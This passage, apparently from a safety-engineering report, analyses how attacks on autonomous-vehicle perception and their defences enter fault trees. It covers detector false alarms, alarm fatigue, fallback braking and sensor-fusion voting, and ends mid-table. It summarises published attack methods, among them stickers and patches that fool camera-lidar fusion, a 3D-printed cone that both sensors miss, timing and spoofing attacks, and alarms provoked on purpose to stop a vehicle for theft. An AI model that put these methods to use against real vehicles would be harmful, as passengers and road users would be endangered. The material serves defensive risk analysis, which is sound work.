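
### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

Leaf N is about stop signs, but most published accuracies are averages over many classes. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, adversarial training reduced average recall over 80 classes by 1.2 points. If the average weights every class equally and the entire loss fell on one class, recall for that class would drop by 96 points. Recall for stop signs could also stay the same, or even improve, if other classes lost more.

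Other results can narrow this range. The sticker attack succeeded against the retrained detector in 19.0% of pictures. Unless stickers make signs easier to find, the detector misses at most about a fifth of the ordinary stop signs in the same pictures. This limit is useful for checking the arithmetic but far too high for a safety estimate.

The error rate per picture also differs from the error rate per junction. Suppose a vehicle takes 20 pictures as it approaches a sign and needs to recognize the sign in at least three. If retraining reduces the recognition rate from 90% to 80% per picture and the errors are independent, the chance of recognizing the sign fewer than three times is still below one in a billion. But if the additional errors all occur at the same signs, such as those in front of a low sun, the vehicle misses these signs completely, and up to 10% of its approaches fail.

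The distinction between transient and conditional errors matters in practice because repeated pictures correct most transient errors but almost no conditional ones. For a conditional error, the analyst should replace N with an AND gate over the condition and the resulting error, such as "low sun behind the sign" and "the retrained recognizer misses it". If low sun already appears elsewhere in the tree, both places should share one leaf.

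To estimate these leaves, developers can run the original and retrained recognizers on the same recorded approaches to ordinary stop signs and list every sign that only one of them misses. If the retrained recognizer misses none of 300 signs that the original recognizes, its true rate of new misses could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The approaches also have to cover the weather, light and seasons in which the vehicle will drive. In the simulations by Lechner and colleagues, adversarial training did the most damage in autumn, a season missing from the training data.

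## Anomaly detection: false alarms and the actions they trigger

An anomaly detector affects the vehicle only through its alarms, so its side effects depend on how many alarms are false and on the fallback action, which is what the vehicle does after an alarm.

### How a detector recognizes an attack

Some detectors measure how far a picture lies from the training data. Developers summarize ordinary pictures statistically, for example by the average and spread of the features that a network computes from them, and the detector flags any picture too far from that summary. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it can flag a harmless picture, such as one of a sign with snow on it, and can miss an attack that stays within the normal range. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on camera pictures from a driving simulator. The method recognized every picture with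 the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabilizer, but it labeled almost everything else as electromagnetic interference, including 99.3% of the ordinary pictures.

A detector can also compare the recognizer's outputs before and after preprocessing. If the recognizer classifies the original picture as "speed limit" and a slightly blurred copy as "stop", the first output probably depended on fine detail that an attacker may have added. The vehicle keeps using the original picture, so the filter cannot remove detail needed for recognition. However, a large printed sticker survives most filters, and both outputs may then be the same wrong class. Blurring alone can also change the output for a distant sign that covers only a few pixels, which causes a false alarm.

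Detectors can also check whether readings are consistent over time and with physics. A real stop sign does not become a speed limit sign between two pictures, and it grows in the image at a rate that matches the vehicle's speed. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) compares the sets of objects that a lidar system detects in consecutive scans, dividing the number of objects in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio was about 0.8 in normal driving and mostly below 0.3 under three standard attacks. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an altered stop sign made a perception system's readings inconsistent from picture to picture. Consistency checks are weak against a sticker that works from every distance, because the wrong reading is then steady. They can also raise a false alarm when a passing truck briefly hides the sign.

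Developers can also train a detector on examples of attacks. Sahu and colleagues built a small neural network that compares three overlapping camera views at two successive moments. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of the model that controls a robot arm. Both detectors learn what known attacks look like, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of attack.

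### The threshold

Most detectors compute a score for each picture and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the scores of ordinary pictures follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacked pictures follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 3.09 keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1% but catches only 46% of attacks. A threshold of 1.72 catches 90% of them, but the false-alarm rate rises to 4.3%. To catch 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the two means would have to be 4.4 standard deviations apart, which requires a better detector because moving the threshold does not change the distance between them.

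Developers usually set the threshold on ordinary pictures, which they have in large numbers, so the false-alarm rate they choose holds only for driving that resembles those pictures. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a vehicle that switches to backup software after an intrusion alarm, and warns that an inaccurate model of normal behavior can cause many false alarms or missed attacks.

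The false-alarm rate, like the misreading rate, can be measured per picture or per encounter, where an encounter is one approach to a sign. At 20 pictures a second, a rate of 0.1% per picture means one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. If an approach takes 20 pictures and the errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% per encounter requires a rate of 0.005% per picture. Errors that cluster at a few signs affect fewer encounters, but a vehicle with one of those signs on its daily route may brake there each time it passes.

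### Ten attacks in a million encounters

Suppose a fleet's vehicles approach a million signs and an attacker has altered the sign in ten of these encounters. The detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per encounter:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No attack | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

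Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real, or 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any attack rate *r*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

P(attack | alarm) = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

An alarm is still strong evidence of an attack. It multiplies the odds by *d*/*f*, here 900, raising them from 1:99,999 to about 1:111. Few alarms are real because attacks were so improbable beforehand.

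A higher detection rate barely changes the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all ten attacks, 10 of 1,010 alarms would be real, or 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise the share to 8%. The attack rate matters just as much. With 1,000 attacks in a million encounters, 47% of the alarms would be real, so the same detector's alarms could be much more reliable in one place than in another.

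### Rates measured in 2026

In tests by Sahu and colleagues, their trained detector identified all 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarms on 1,780 ordinary ones. Even if these samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 ordinary samples without a false alarm. The samples also came from one simulated route at one-second intervals, so many resembled each other. An older detector in the same comparison misjudged 2.5% of the ordinary samples, a rate that would produce 25,000 false alarms in a million ordinary encounters.

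Horiba and colleagues tested their detector on a simulated robot arm while a misleading patch appeared in its camera image 3 or 10 times per run:

| Patch appearances per run | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.76% | 0.39% | 92.71% |
| 10 | 84.91% | 0.71% | 96.45% |

The share of real alarms in the last column is far higher than the 0.9% in the vehicle's example because the test contained so many attacks. This detector actually has worse detection and false-alarm rates. By Bayes' rule, the patch must have been present in about 6% of the pictures in the first row and 19% in the second. If it appeared in only 10 of a million pictures, the share of real alarms would fall to 0.2% and 0.1%. An analyst should therefore take the detection and false-alarm rates from a study and recompute the share of real alarms using the system's own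 attack rate.

The detection rate can fall sharply when the attacker tries to avoid detection. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) tested several monitors in a simulated lane-keeping system, with the false-alarm rate set to 1%. Ordinary attacks triggered alarms 66% to 100% of the time, but an attack that kept the false sensor values close to the expected ones triggered them less than 2.4% of the time.

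### Adaptive attacks and the limits of detection

Detectors of small image changes have done poorly against attackers who know about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods and bypassed all of them. Several failed even against an attacker who did not know which defense was in use. Each method relied on a property that seemed to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones, but the attacks showed that attacked images do not need to have it.

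Sahu and colleagues tested their detector only against attackers who did not know about it. They argue that evading it would be difficult because the attacker would have to produce very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for those two attacks, but it doesn't apply to a printed sticker, which the attacker can redesign at home until the detector accepts it.

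Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general limit. Call a detector robust on a picture at distance ε if two things hold: the system classifies the original correctly without an alarm, and for every altered version within distance ε it either gives the correct class or raises an alarm. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without needing an alarm:

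1. Run the detector on the picture. If it raises no alarm, use the class it gives.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all pictures within ε/2 of this one for a picture that raises none, and use that picture's class.

The search always succeeds because the original lies within ε/2 of the altered picture and raises no alarm. Any other picture it finds lies at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector classifies that picture correctly too. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject ordinary pictures more often.

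The classifier is impractical because searching every nearby picture would take far too long, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and building the classifier from a detector requires no additional data. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one is therefore suspicious, though nobody has proved that unlimited computation could not help.

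Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best of the time. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Results backed by a mathematical guarantee matched the theorem relating detectors to classifiers at half the distance. A classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. An analyst can apply the same check by comparing a detector's reported robust accuracy at 8/255 with that of the best classifiers at 4/255.

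The proof works only if the measure of change is a true distance, so that the change from A to C is never larger than the changes from A to B and B to C combined. The usual measure of a sticker, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not have this property, so the theorem does not show whether detecting a sticker is easier than reading the sign correctly despite it. Only an adaptive test can establish the detection rate for the stop sign.

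### False braking on public roads

In the detector's side-effect branch, a false alarm leads to needless braking and then a rear-end collision. Official records of automatic emergency braking include examples of the last two steps. The systems in the cases below were designed to detect obstacles, not attacks, and braked when drivers saw no reason to.

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their front camera software could brake suddenly and earlier than drivers expected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. The remedy was to retune it, which amounts to moving a threshold. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose systems may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly.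 NHTSA has also investigated false braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, and separately in its Insight and Passport. The records contain these numbers:

| Vehicles | Reports | Reports with a crash | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 376 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 6.9% |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (consumer complaints) | 1,294 | 31 | 2.4% |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 0.6% |

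These shares presumably overstate the probability that needless braking causes a crash, because a driver who has been hit is more likely to file a report than one who was only startled. The records also don't give the number of false activations per kilometer. They support including the branch in the tree, but at most suggest a rough upper range for the leaf R, a car following too closely to stop.

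False activations also vary in severity. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority were very brief and slowed the truck by five miles per hour. Of the complaints about the CR-V and Accord, 50 alleged an injury but only 31 a crash, so at least 19 alleged an injury without a crash. The vehicle's top event covers only collisions, so an analyst who wants to count passengers hurt by the braking itself has to widen it. American Honda's *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026) attributes unexpected deceleration in some of these cars to software programming issues and instructs dealers to install a new version.

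### Spurious trips

Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries have long dealt with the same problem. Their plants have automatic safety systems that close valves or stop machines when a sensor signals danger. Designers usually make these systems fail-safe, so that a broken sensor or lost power also triggers the shutdown. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes how, as a side effect, systems built this way tend to activate when nothing is wrong.

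*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three types of spurious activation. In spurious operation, one component, such as a sensor, activates without cause. In a spurious trip, the whole safety function activates without cause, and in a spurious shutdown, the process stops. The effects include lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the plant restarts.

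On the vehicle, a false alarm on a single image is a spurious operation. If the software then starts the fallback action, that is a spurious trip, and if the vehicle stops in its lane as a result, that is a spurious shutdown. By separating these stages, an analyst can see where another condition could prevent one from leading to the next. For example, the software could require alarms on several consecutive images before it acts, or stop braking once the alarm clears. The industrial standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. A developer of an attack detector could set such a limit per million encounters before choosing the detection threshold.

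A chemical plant is usually safer after a shutdown, but a stopped vehicle may be in the way. Vehicle engineers call the state that a vehicle should reach after a failure a minimal risk condition, and the maneuver that gets it there a minimal risk maneuver. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that such a maneuver can itself be unsafe, and that simply stopping does not guarantee an acceptable risk. Even a good stopping place can become dangerous as traffic changes. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

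A stop can also be harmless in some circumstances. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) covers a driverless vehicle that shields slow-moving roadworks. The analysis does not count unintended full braking in safe-halt mode as a hazard, because the vehicle is already moving very slowly. It separately lists an unintended switch into that mode next to moving traffic.

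### Choosing the fallback action

The vehicle's designers can choose among several responses to an alarm. This version of the side-effect branch covers three of them:

- The response to a false alarm causes a collision (AND)
  - D: the detector is on
  - FA: the detector raises a false alarm
  - The fallback action goes wrong (OR)
    - Hard braking (AND)
      - KB: the designers chose hard braking
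      - R: a car is following too closely to stop
    - Slowing (AND)
      - KS: the designers chose gradual slowing
      - Q: the driver behind does not react even to gradual slowing
    - Handover (AND)
      - KH: the designers chose to hand over control
      - U: the person takes over and makes a dangerous mistake

KB, KS and KH are decisions, like D, so they do not appear in the minimal cut sets. Hard braking gives the set {FA, R}, slowing gives {FA, Q} and handover gives {FA, U}. Each set has two events, but the probabilities of the sets can differ widely.

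Suppose the vehicle and a car behind it are both traveling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 7 m/s². If the vehicle also brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by 21 meters before both stop, so a driver following at 10 meters will hit it. If the vehicle instead slows at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 3 meters before the car behind is the slower of the two. The same driver easily avoids the collision, so Q requires an extremely small gap or an inattentive driver.

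Slowing costs some protection against real attacks because the vehicle needs more room to stop. These are the four main options when the alarm comes 50 meters before the stop line:

| Fallback action | After a real attack | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, 7 m/s² | The vehicle stops within 14 meters | A car less than 21 meters behind may hit it |
| Slowing, 2 m/s² | The vehicle stops within 48 meters | A car more than 3 meters behind can usually avoid it |
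| Handing over | The person has 3.6 seconds before the stop line | A startled person may brake or steer wrongly |
| Ignoring the alarm | The attack proceeds as if there were no detector | Traffic is not affected |

Slowing looks only slightly better than the other options in this example. If the alarm came 30 meters before the line, the vehicle would reach the junction at about 31 km/h. The designers could let it brake harder when less distance remains, but late alarms would then be the most dangerous because harder braking raises the risk of being hit from behind.

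Handing over at full speed is a poor choice for this vehicle because the person in the driver's seat needs a few seconds to respond and has only that long. If the vehicle slows at 2 m/s² as it hands over, the person has almost seven seconds before it stops. In the tree, the detector then blocks the attack only if the person responds or the slowing alone is enough.

A vehicle that ignores an alarm could drive on and still send the picture to the operator. A million encounters produce 1,009 such pictures, which someone can review in a few hours. A road crew can then remove the sticker before many other vehicles pass. Because this does not block the attack on the vehicle that raised the alarm, the analyst should attach a recording-only detector to later encounters with the same sign.

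In the example of a million encounters, the harm from false alarms depends on whether the car brakes hard or slows gradually. Suppose another car is too close to avoid a collision in 2% of hard stops and 0.1% of gradual ones. The 1,000 false alarms would then cause 20 collisions with hard braking and one with gradual slowing. The detector catches nine attacks, so it prevents at most nine collisions. With the same detector and threshold, hard braking would therefore cause more collisions than the detector could prevent. These percentages are invented, and finding the attack rate at which a detector prevents more harm than it causes needs a fuller calculation.

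Experiments with robots show the same dependence. When the detector of Horiba and colleagues raises an alarm, the system suppresses an internal signal associated with the patch. Constant suppression reduced one model's success rate in attack-free runs from 54.4% to 35.2%, so each unnecessary response does considerable damage. Suppressing the signal only after an alarm left the rate at 54.6%, because false alarms were rare, and raised success under the more frequent attack from 26.0% to 32.4%. With a second model, suppression after an alarm lowered attack-free success from 41.4% to 36.6% and raised success under attack by at most 1.4 points. With 500 runs per setting, chance could explain either difference, but the results give no reason to install the defense on that model.

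A cautious response can also fail without causing a crash. Sahu and colleagues simulated two driving programs, and the one with a safety controller lost less of its performance under attack. But on a route with no attack, that program drove so slowly and made so many needless stops that it ran out of time after completing 74% of it.

### Alarms that an attacker triggers on purpose

An attacker may want to set off the detector's alarm rather than fool the recognizer. If the vehicle brakes hard whenever it detects an altered sign, anyone who can alter a sign can make it brake. The alteration only has to look suspicious to the detector, which is much easier to achieve than misleading the recognizer.

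Let E stand for "the attacker provokes an alarm". In the side-effect branch, E joins FA under an OR gate, which adds {E, R} to the minimal cut sets for hard braking. Lowering the false-alarm rate does not remove this route, because the alarm correctly detects a tampered sign, and a more sensitive detector may make the attack easier. The attacker can also choose a busy road where cars follow closely, making R much more likely than on an average road. Multiplying P(E) by the average probability of R would then underestimate the probability that both occur.

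Researchers have described several attackers with such aims, although their attacks do not work by provoking a detector. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), the attacker inserts false stop signs or red lights into the camera's data to make the vehicle stop safely, then steals it or its cargo. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) includes an attack that makes another car appear to enter the vehicle's lane, forcing emergency braking that may injure passengers. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, used malware hidden in a lidar sensor to force a real autonomous vehicle into an emergency stop that looked like an ordinary fault.

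The robbery shows that a gentle fallback action is not a complete solution. Slowing to a stop protects the vehicle from the car behind but leaves it exposed to a thief at the roadside. Theft is not a collision, so it should be the top event of a separate tree, and the same leaf D should appear in both trees. Slowing without stopping, or recording the alarm and driving on, gives the thief less opportunity. Requiring a second, independent detector to raise an alarm before the vehicle acts also makes the fallback harder to provoke, provided that one sticker cannot trigger both detectors.

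### Alarms that people learn to ignore

When the fallback action depends on a person, false alarms also weaken the defense against real attacks, because they give that person good reason to expect that the next alarm is false too. In the vehicle example, someone who rides past 20 signs a day has about seven false alarms a year and encounters an altered sign about once in 14 years. A remote operator who handles alarms from the whole fleet sees more of them, but there is still a 50% chance that none of the first 77 was real. In the Honda complaints, many owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal operation.

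The analyst can draw this as a counter-node J, which is true when the person has learned to ignore alarms. The attack then succeeds if attack ∧ ¬(D ∧ ¬J) is true, so it can succeed even when the detector catches it. An attacker can make J true by provoking harmless alarms for a few weeks before the real attack, but ordinary false alarms have the same effect. The habit of ignoring alarms builds up over many encounters and the tree describes only one, so the analyst has to estimate the probability of J from the number of alarms each person receives.

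Because of J, raising the detection threshold can stop more attacks. Suppose a sensitive detector catches 90% of attacks, but people respond to only half of its alarms, so it stops 45% of attacks. A higher threshold that catches 70% may raise so few false alarms that people respond to 90% of them. It would then stop 63% of attacks and cause fewer needless handovers. Tests of the detector alone cannot show this difference, so developers have to measure how people respond after months of use.

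## Sensor fusion and ensembles: voting, disagreement and shared weaknesses

Analysts usually draw sensor fusion and ensembles as redundancy, with the camera and the lidar, or several recognizers, as separate channels under an AND gate or a voting gate. An attack then succeeds only if more than one channel fails. If the camera and the lidar each miss 10% of attacked objects, an AND gate gives a miss rate of 1%. This figure assumes that the channels fail independently and that the vehicle reacts to anything either one detects, but many fused systems meet neither condition.

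### Early, mid-level and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and a final step compares the results. A typical rule projects the box around a lidar detection into the camera image and checks whether it overlaps a box from the camera software. The designers must also decide how the vehicle treats an object that only one sensor reports. If the vehicle reacts to objects reported by either sensor, it misses an object only when both sensors miss it, and the AND gate is correct. If it reacts only to objects that both sensors report, one miss is enough, so the analyst needs an OR gate. The stricter rule also filters out phantom objects that only one sensor reports.

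Early fusion combines the data before any detection, for example by attaching the color of the matching camera pixel to each lidar point. According to *SoK*, the review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, early fusion lets a network learn from both sensors jointly but needs a lot of computing power and precise calibration. Mid-level fusion, the most common choice in recent designs, runs each sensor's data through its own network and then merges the resulting features.

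Early and mid-level fusion produce a single result, without separate votes from each sensor. An AND gate joining "camera fooled" and "lidar fooled" therefore represents a comparison that the software never makes. The tree should instead have one leaf for each attack on the fused network, with a success rate measured on the whole network.

Fusion also helps less with road signs than with obstacles. Lidar and radar measure shape, distance and speed but give little information about color or lettering. If a sticker makes the camera software read a stop sign as a speed limit, lidar can confirm that there is a plate at the roadside but can't reveal the error, whereas a digital map can. Most published experiments concern cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, which lidar detects well, so they test fusion on easier cases than stop signs.

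### Attacks on one sensor

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six detectors that fuse camera and lidar data at an early or middle stage. They changed only the camera pictures and left the lidar data intact. One attack put a patch on the target object, and the other put a patch on the road to hide everything near it. For the first attack, the table gives the detector's confidence that the target is there. For the second, it gives the mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Both run from 0 to 1:

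| Detector | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on object | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
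| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The intact lidar data gave little protection against the patch on the object. Confidence fell by 79% on average in the fused detectors and by 90% in the camera-only detector. The patch distorts the camera features, which the network mixes with the lidar features before detection. The patch on the road harmed only the two BEVFusion models, so detectors with the same sensors can have very different weaknesses.

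The attacker needs the internals of each detector to calculate the patch, and a detector may still detect an object at lower confidence. The patch also lowers confidence when printed. Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and inserted the pictures into 30 recorded frames, and the average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

The same dependence on one sensor appears in systems that fuse camera and radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked one sensor at a time in five such models. Strong vertical motion blur, which sound waves can cause, lowered the mAP of a detector called CRN by 25% and increased the average error of two distance estimators more than fourfold. Deleting 70% of the radar points changed each of these three results by less than 3%.

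Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly generate candidate objects from the picture and keep only the radar points that match a candidate. This filters out false radar points, but the radar presumably cannot restore an object that the camera software has lost. The researchers used a different kind of blur to imitate dust on the lens, and even its mildest setting doubled one estimator's error. Since the attack and the dirty lens can each cause harm without a radar failure, a blurred picture belongs directly under the failure of the fused model in the tree, with the two causes as inputs to an OR gate.

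An attack on the lidar alone can also succeed. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes the frustum attack, which adds false lidar points where they are consistent with the camera image. Cross-checking the two sensors therefore does not reveal the attack.

### One object that fools both sensors

A vehicle with late fusion that reacts to every detection should withstand an attack on one sensor. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for an object that both sensors would miss. They took digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car and shifted the points on their surfaces by about 3 centimeters on average, until neither the camera nor the lidar network detected the object. Changing the shape works on both sensors because it alters both the camera image and the lidar's distance measurements.

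The tests covered four pairings of lidar and camera networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, in 100 recorded road scenes. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have helped. The success rate was at least 91% for every object and pairing, and 100% for the cone. Random changes of a similar size succeeded only 8% of the time, so the attacks worked because of the careful design of the shape.

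Both networks failed to detect a small 3D-printed version of the cone in 18 of 20 positions, while at least one network detected an ordinary cone in 19. In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one. The attacker needed full knowledge of the networks to design an object, but objects designed for one pair of networks fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time.

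Adding a third sensor may not solve the problem. Cao and colleagues suggest that radar could make the attack harder but note that an altered shape may affect radar too. *Navigating Threats* describes an object with a smooth metal surface to deflect radar, a color patch to mislead the camera software and reflective properties to interfere with lidar. The object had a high success rate against all three sensors on a real test vehicle.

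Attackers can also make two sensors agree on something that isn't there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into camera images and matching points into the lidar data. The detector reported the phantom in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. They simulated the sensor data rather than building the infrared projector and lidar spoofer that a real attacker would need to aim and synchronize. Their detector, PointPillars, was also originally designed for lidar alone, so it is hard to tell how much the matching picture contributed without a comparison in which only the lidar data are false.

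An object that fools every sensor needs its own leaf, joined with the AND gate under an OR gate. The AND gate then covers only cases in which the sensors fail for separate reasons. For late fusion in the Apollo tests, the object's leaf would have a probability of at least 0.91 once the attacker has placed the object, so the AND gate would barely affect the result.

### Weather, clocks and lost sensors

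Ordinary faults give a more favorable picture of fusion. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, covered parts of the camera pictures with blur, like fog on the lens, and separately removed lidar points at random, as rain and fog do. These are the mAP scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Condition | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Fused |
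|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 35.6 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Camera partly blocked | 20.9 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Lidar points lost | 35.6 | 34.1 | 50.1 |

In every row, the fused detector does better than either sensor would alone. *PoIFusion* (2024) also did clearly better than lidar alone, scoring 68.6 even with half of its cameras blocked. A light version of *DepthFusion* (2025) lost an average of 6.68 points across weather, data-loss and misalignment faults, less than earlier fusion models. An analyst should therefore not assume that losing one sensor disables the whole detector. But BEVFusion depends mainly on lidar and the camera-radar models depend mainly on the camera, so developers have to measure which sensor's loss does the most harm in their own system.

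Data from the wrong moment seem to do more damage than missing data. Fusion software pairs each picture with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest, so a wrong timestamp can make it combine data from two different moments. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) tested such errors in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. When the lidar data were one frame late, the mAP for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7 in the MVXNet detector and from 88.8 to 30.5 in BEVFusion. A camera frame that was late had almost no effect on MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score by 7.4%. With both sensors one frame late, BEVFusion scored 9.6.

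Part of this loss comes from misplaced boxes rather than undetected cars. MVXNet's test data came from a lidar that scans ten times a second, so a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 meters between scans. But in a simulation by Shahriar and colleagues, replayed lidar data made a complete driving system overlook an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the vehicle braked for an object that was no longer there.

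Their attacker tampers with the vehicle's internal network, for instance by taking over the sensors' shared clock. Someone on the street with only a sticker could not do this. But Shahriar and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar damage from small accidental delays. The misaligned clock therefore belongs in the tree as a component failure even if the analyst excludes the attack. It is also a common cause, because all the sensors depend on it.

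Calibration errors have a similar effect. If the lidar's recorded direction is off by one degree, an object 50 meters away appears 87 centimeters to one side. An ordinary stop sign is about 75 centimeters wide, so its lidar box and camera box no longer overlap, and a late-fusion rule treats them as two objects.

How much harm these faults do depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose the vehicle accepts a stop sign only if the lidar confirms that there is a plate at that spot. The rule protects against a stop sign that someone projects onto a wall, but it adds these ways to miss a real one:

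- The vehicle crosses the junction in front of other traffic (AND)
  - T: crossing traffic is in the junction
  - The vehicle rejects a stop sign that the recognizer read correctly (AND)
    - DL: the vehicle requires lidar confirmation
    - The lidar data do not confirm the sign (OR)
      - RF: rain or fog hides the plate from the lidar
      - CK: the sensor clocks are misaligned
      - CA: the calibration is off
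      - LF: the lidar has failed

With DL on, the new minimal cut sets are {T, RF}, {T, CK}, {T, CA} and {T, LF}, none of which needs an attacker. Rain also makes the recognizer misread more signs, so RF is another shared leaf.

The opposite rule is to stop whenever either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign, which moves the problem to the tree's branch for needless braking. If the vehicle instead treats every disagreement between the two as an alarm, the analyst adds the same fallback actions to the tree that follow a detector's alarm.

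The rule also determines how often the vehicle is usable. If each of two sensors is independently out of order on 1% of trips, a vehicle that needs both cannot drive normally on 1.99% of trips. A vehicle that needs only one is unavailable on just 0.01% of trips, but on another 1.98% it drives with a single sensor, without the protection of a second.

### The two-sided vote

In a hypothetical ensemble of three attack detectors, each detector misses 10% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary encounters. The vehicle reacts if at least *k* of the three raise an alarm.

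An attack gets through if at least 4 − *k* of the three detectors miss it, and a false alarm affects the vehicle if at least *k* detectors raise one. The same vote therefore appears in the tree as two gates, which may differ. When one vote is enough, the attack branch needs a 3/3 gate over the misses, and the side-effect branch needs a 1/3 gate over the false alarms. When all three detectors must agree, the attack branch needs a 1/3 gate and the side-effect branch a 3/3 gate. Both branches need a 2/3 gate when two votes are required.

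For independent detectors with a miss rate of *q*, the chance that at least two miss the same attack is 3*q*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*) + *q*<sup>3</sup>. With *q* = 0.1, this is 2.8%. The other values follow in the same way:

| Votes required | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If one of the three detectors is enough to raise an alarm, the system misses very few attacks but raises almost three times as many false alarms as a single detector. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through more than a quarter of the attacks. Requiring two votes produces far fewer missed attacks and false alarms than a single detector, which is why majority voting is popular.

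The same calculation applies to three recognizers that vote on the class of a sign, except that the vote can end without a majority. If they output "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", for example, the designers have to specify what the vehicle does in that case.

### Common causes

The figures for the three detectors depend on independence. Suppose that half of each detector's misses come from a weakness that all three share, such as a type of sticker that appeared in none of their training data. The shared weakness lets an attack past all three with probability 5%, and each detector also misses 5% for reasons of its own. Each still misses almost 10% in total. The chance that at least two miss the same attack is now:

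0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup>) = 0.057

Majority voting therefore misses 5.7% of attacks, twice as many as before. False alarms can have a common cause too, such as low sun that makes every detector report a strange pattern. If half of each detector's false alarms are shared in this way, the rates become:

| Votes required | Attacks missed | False alarms |
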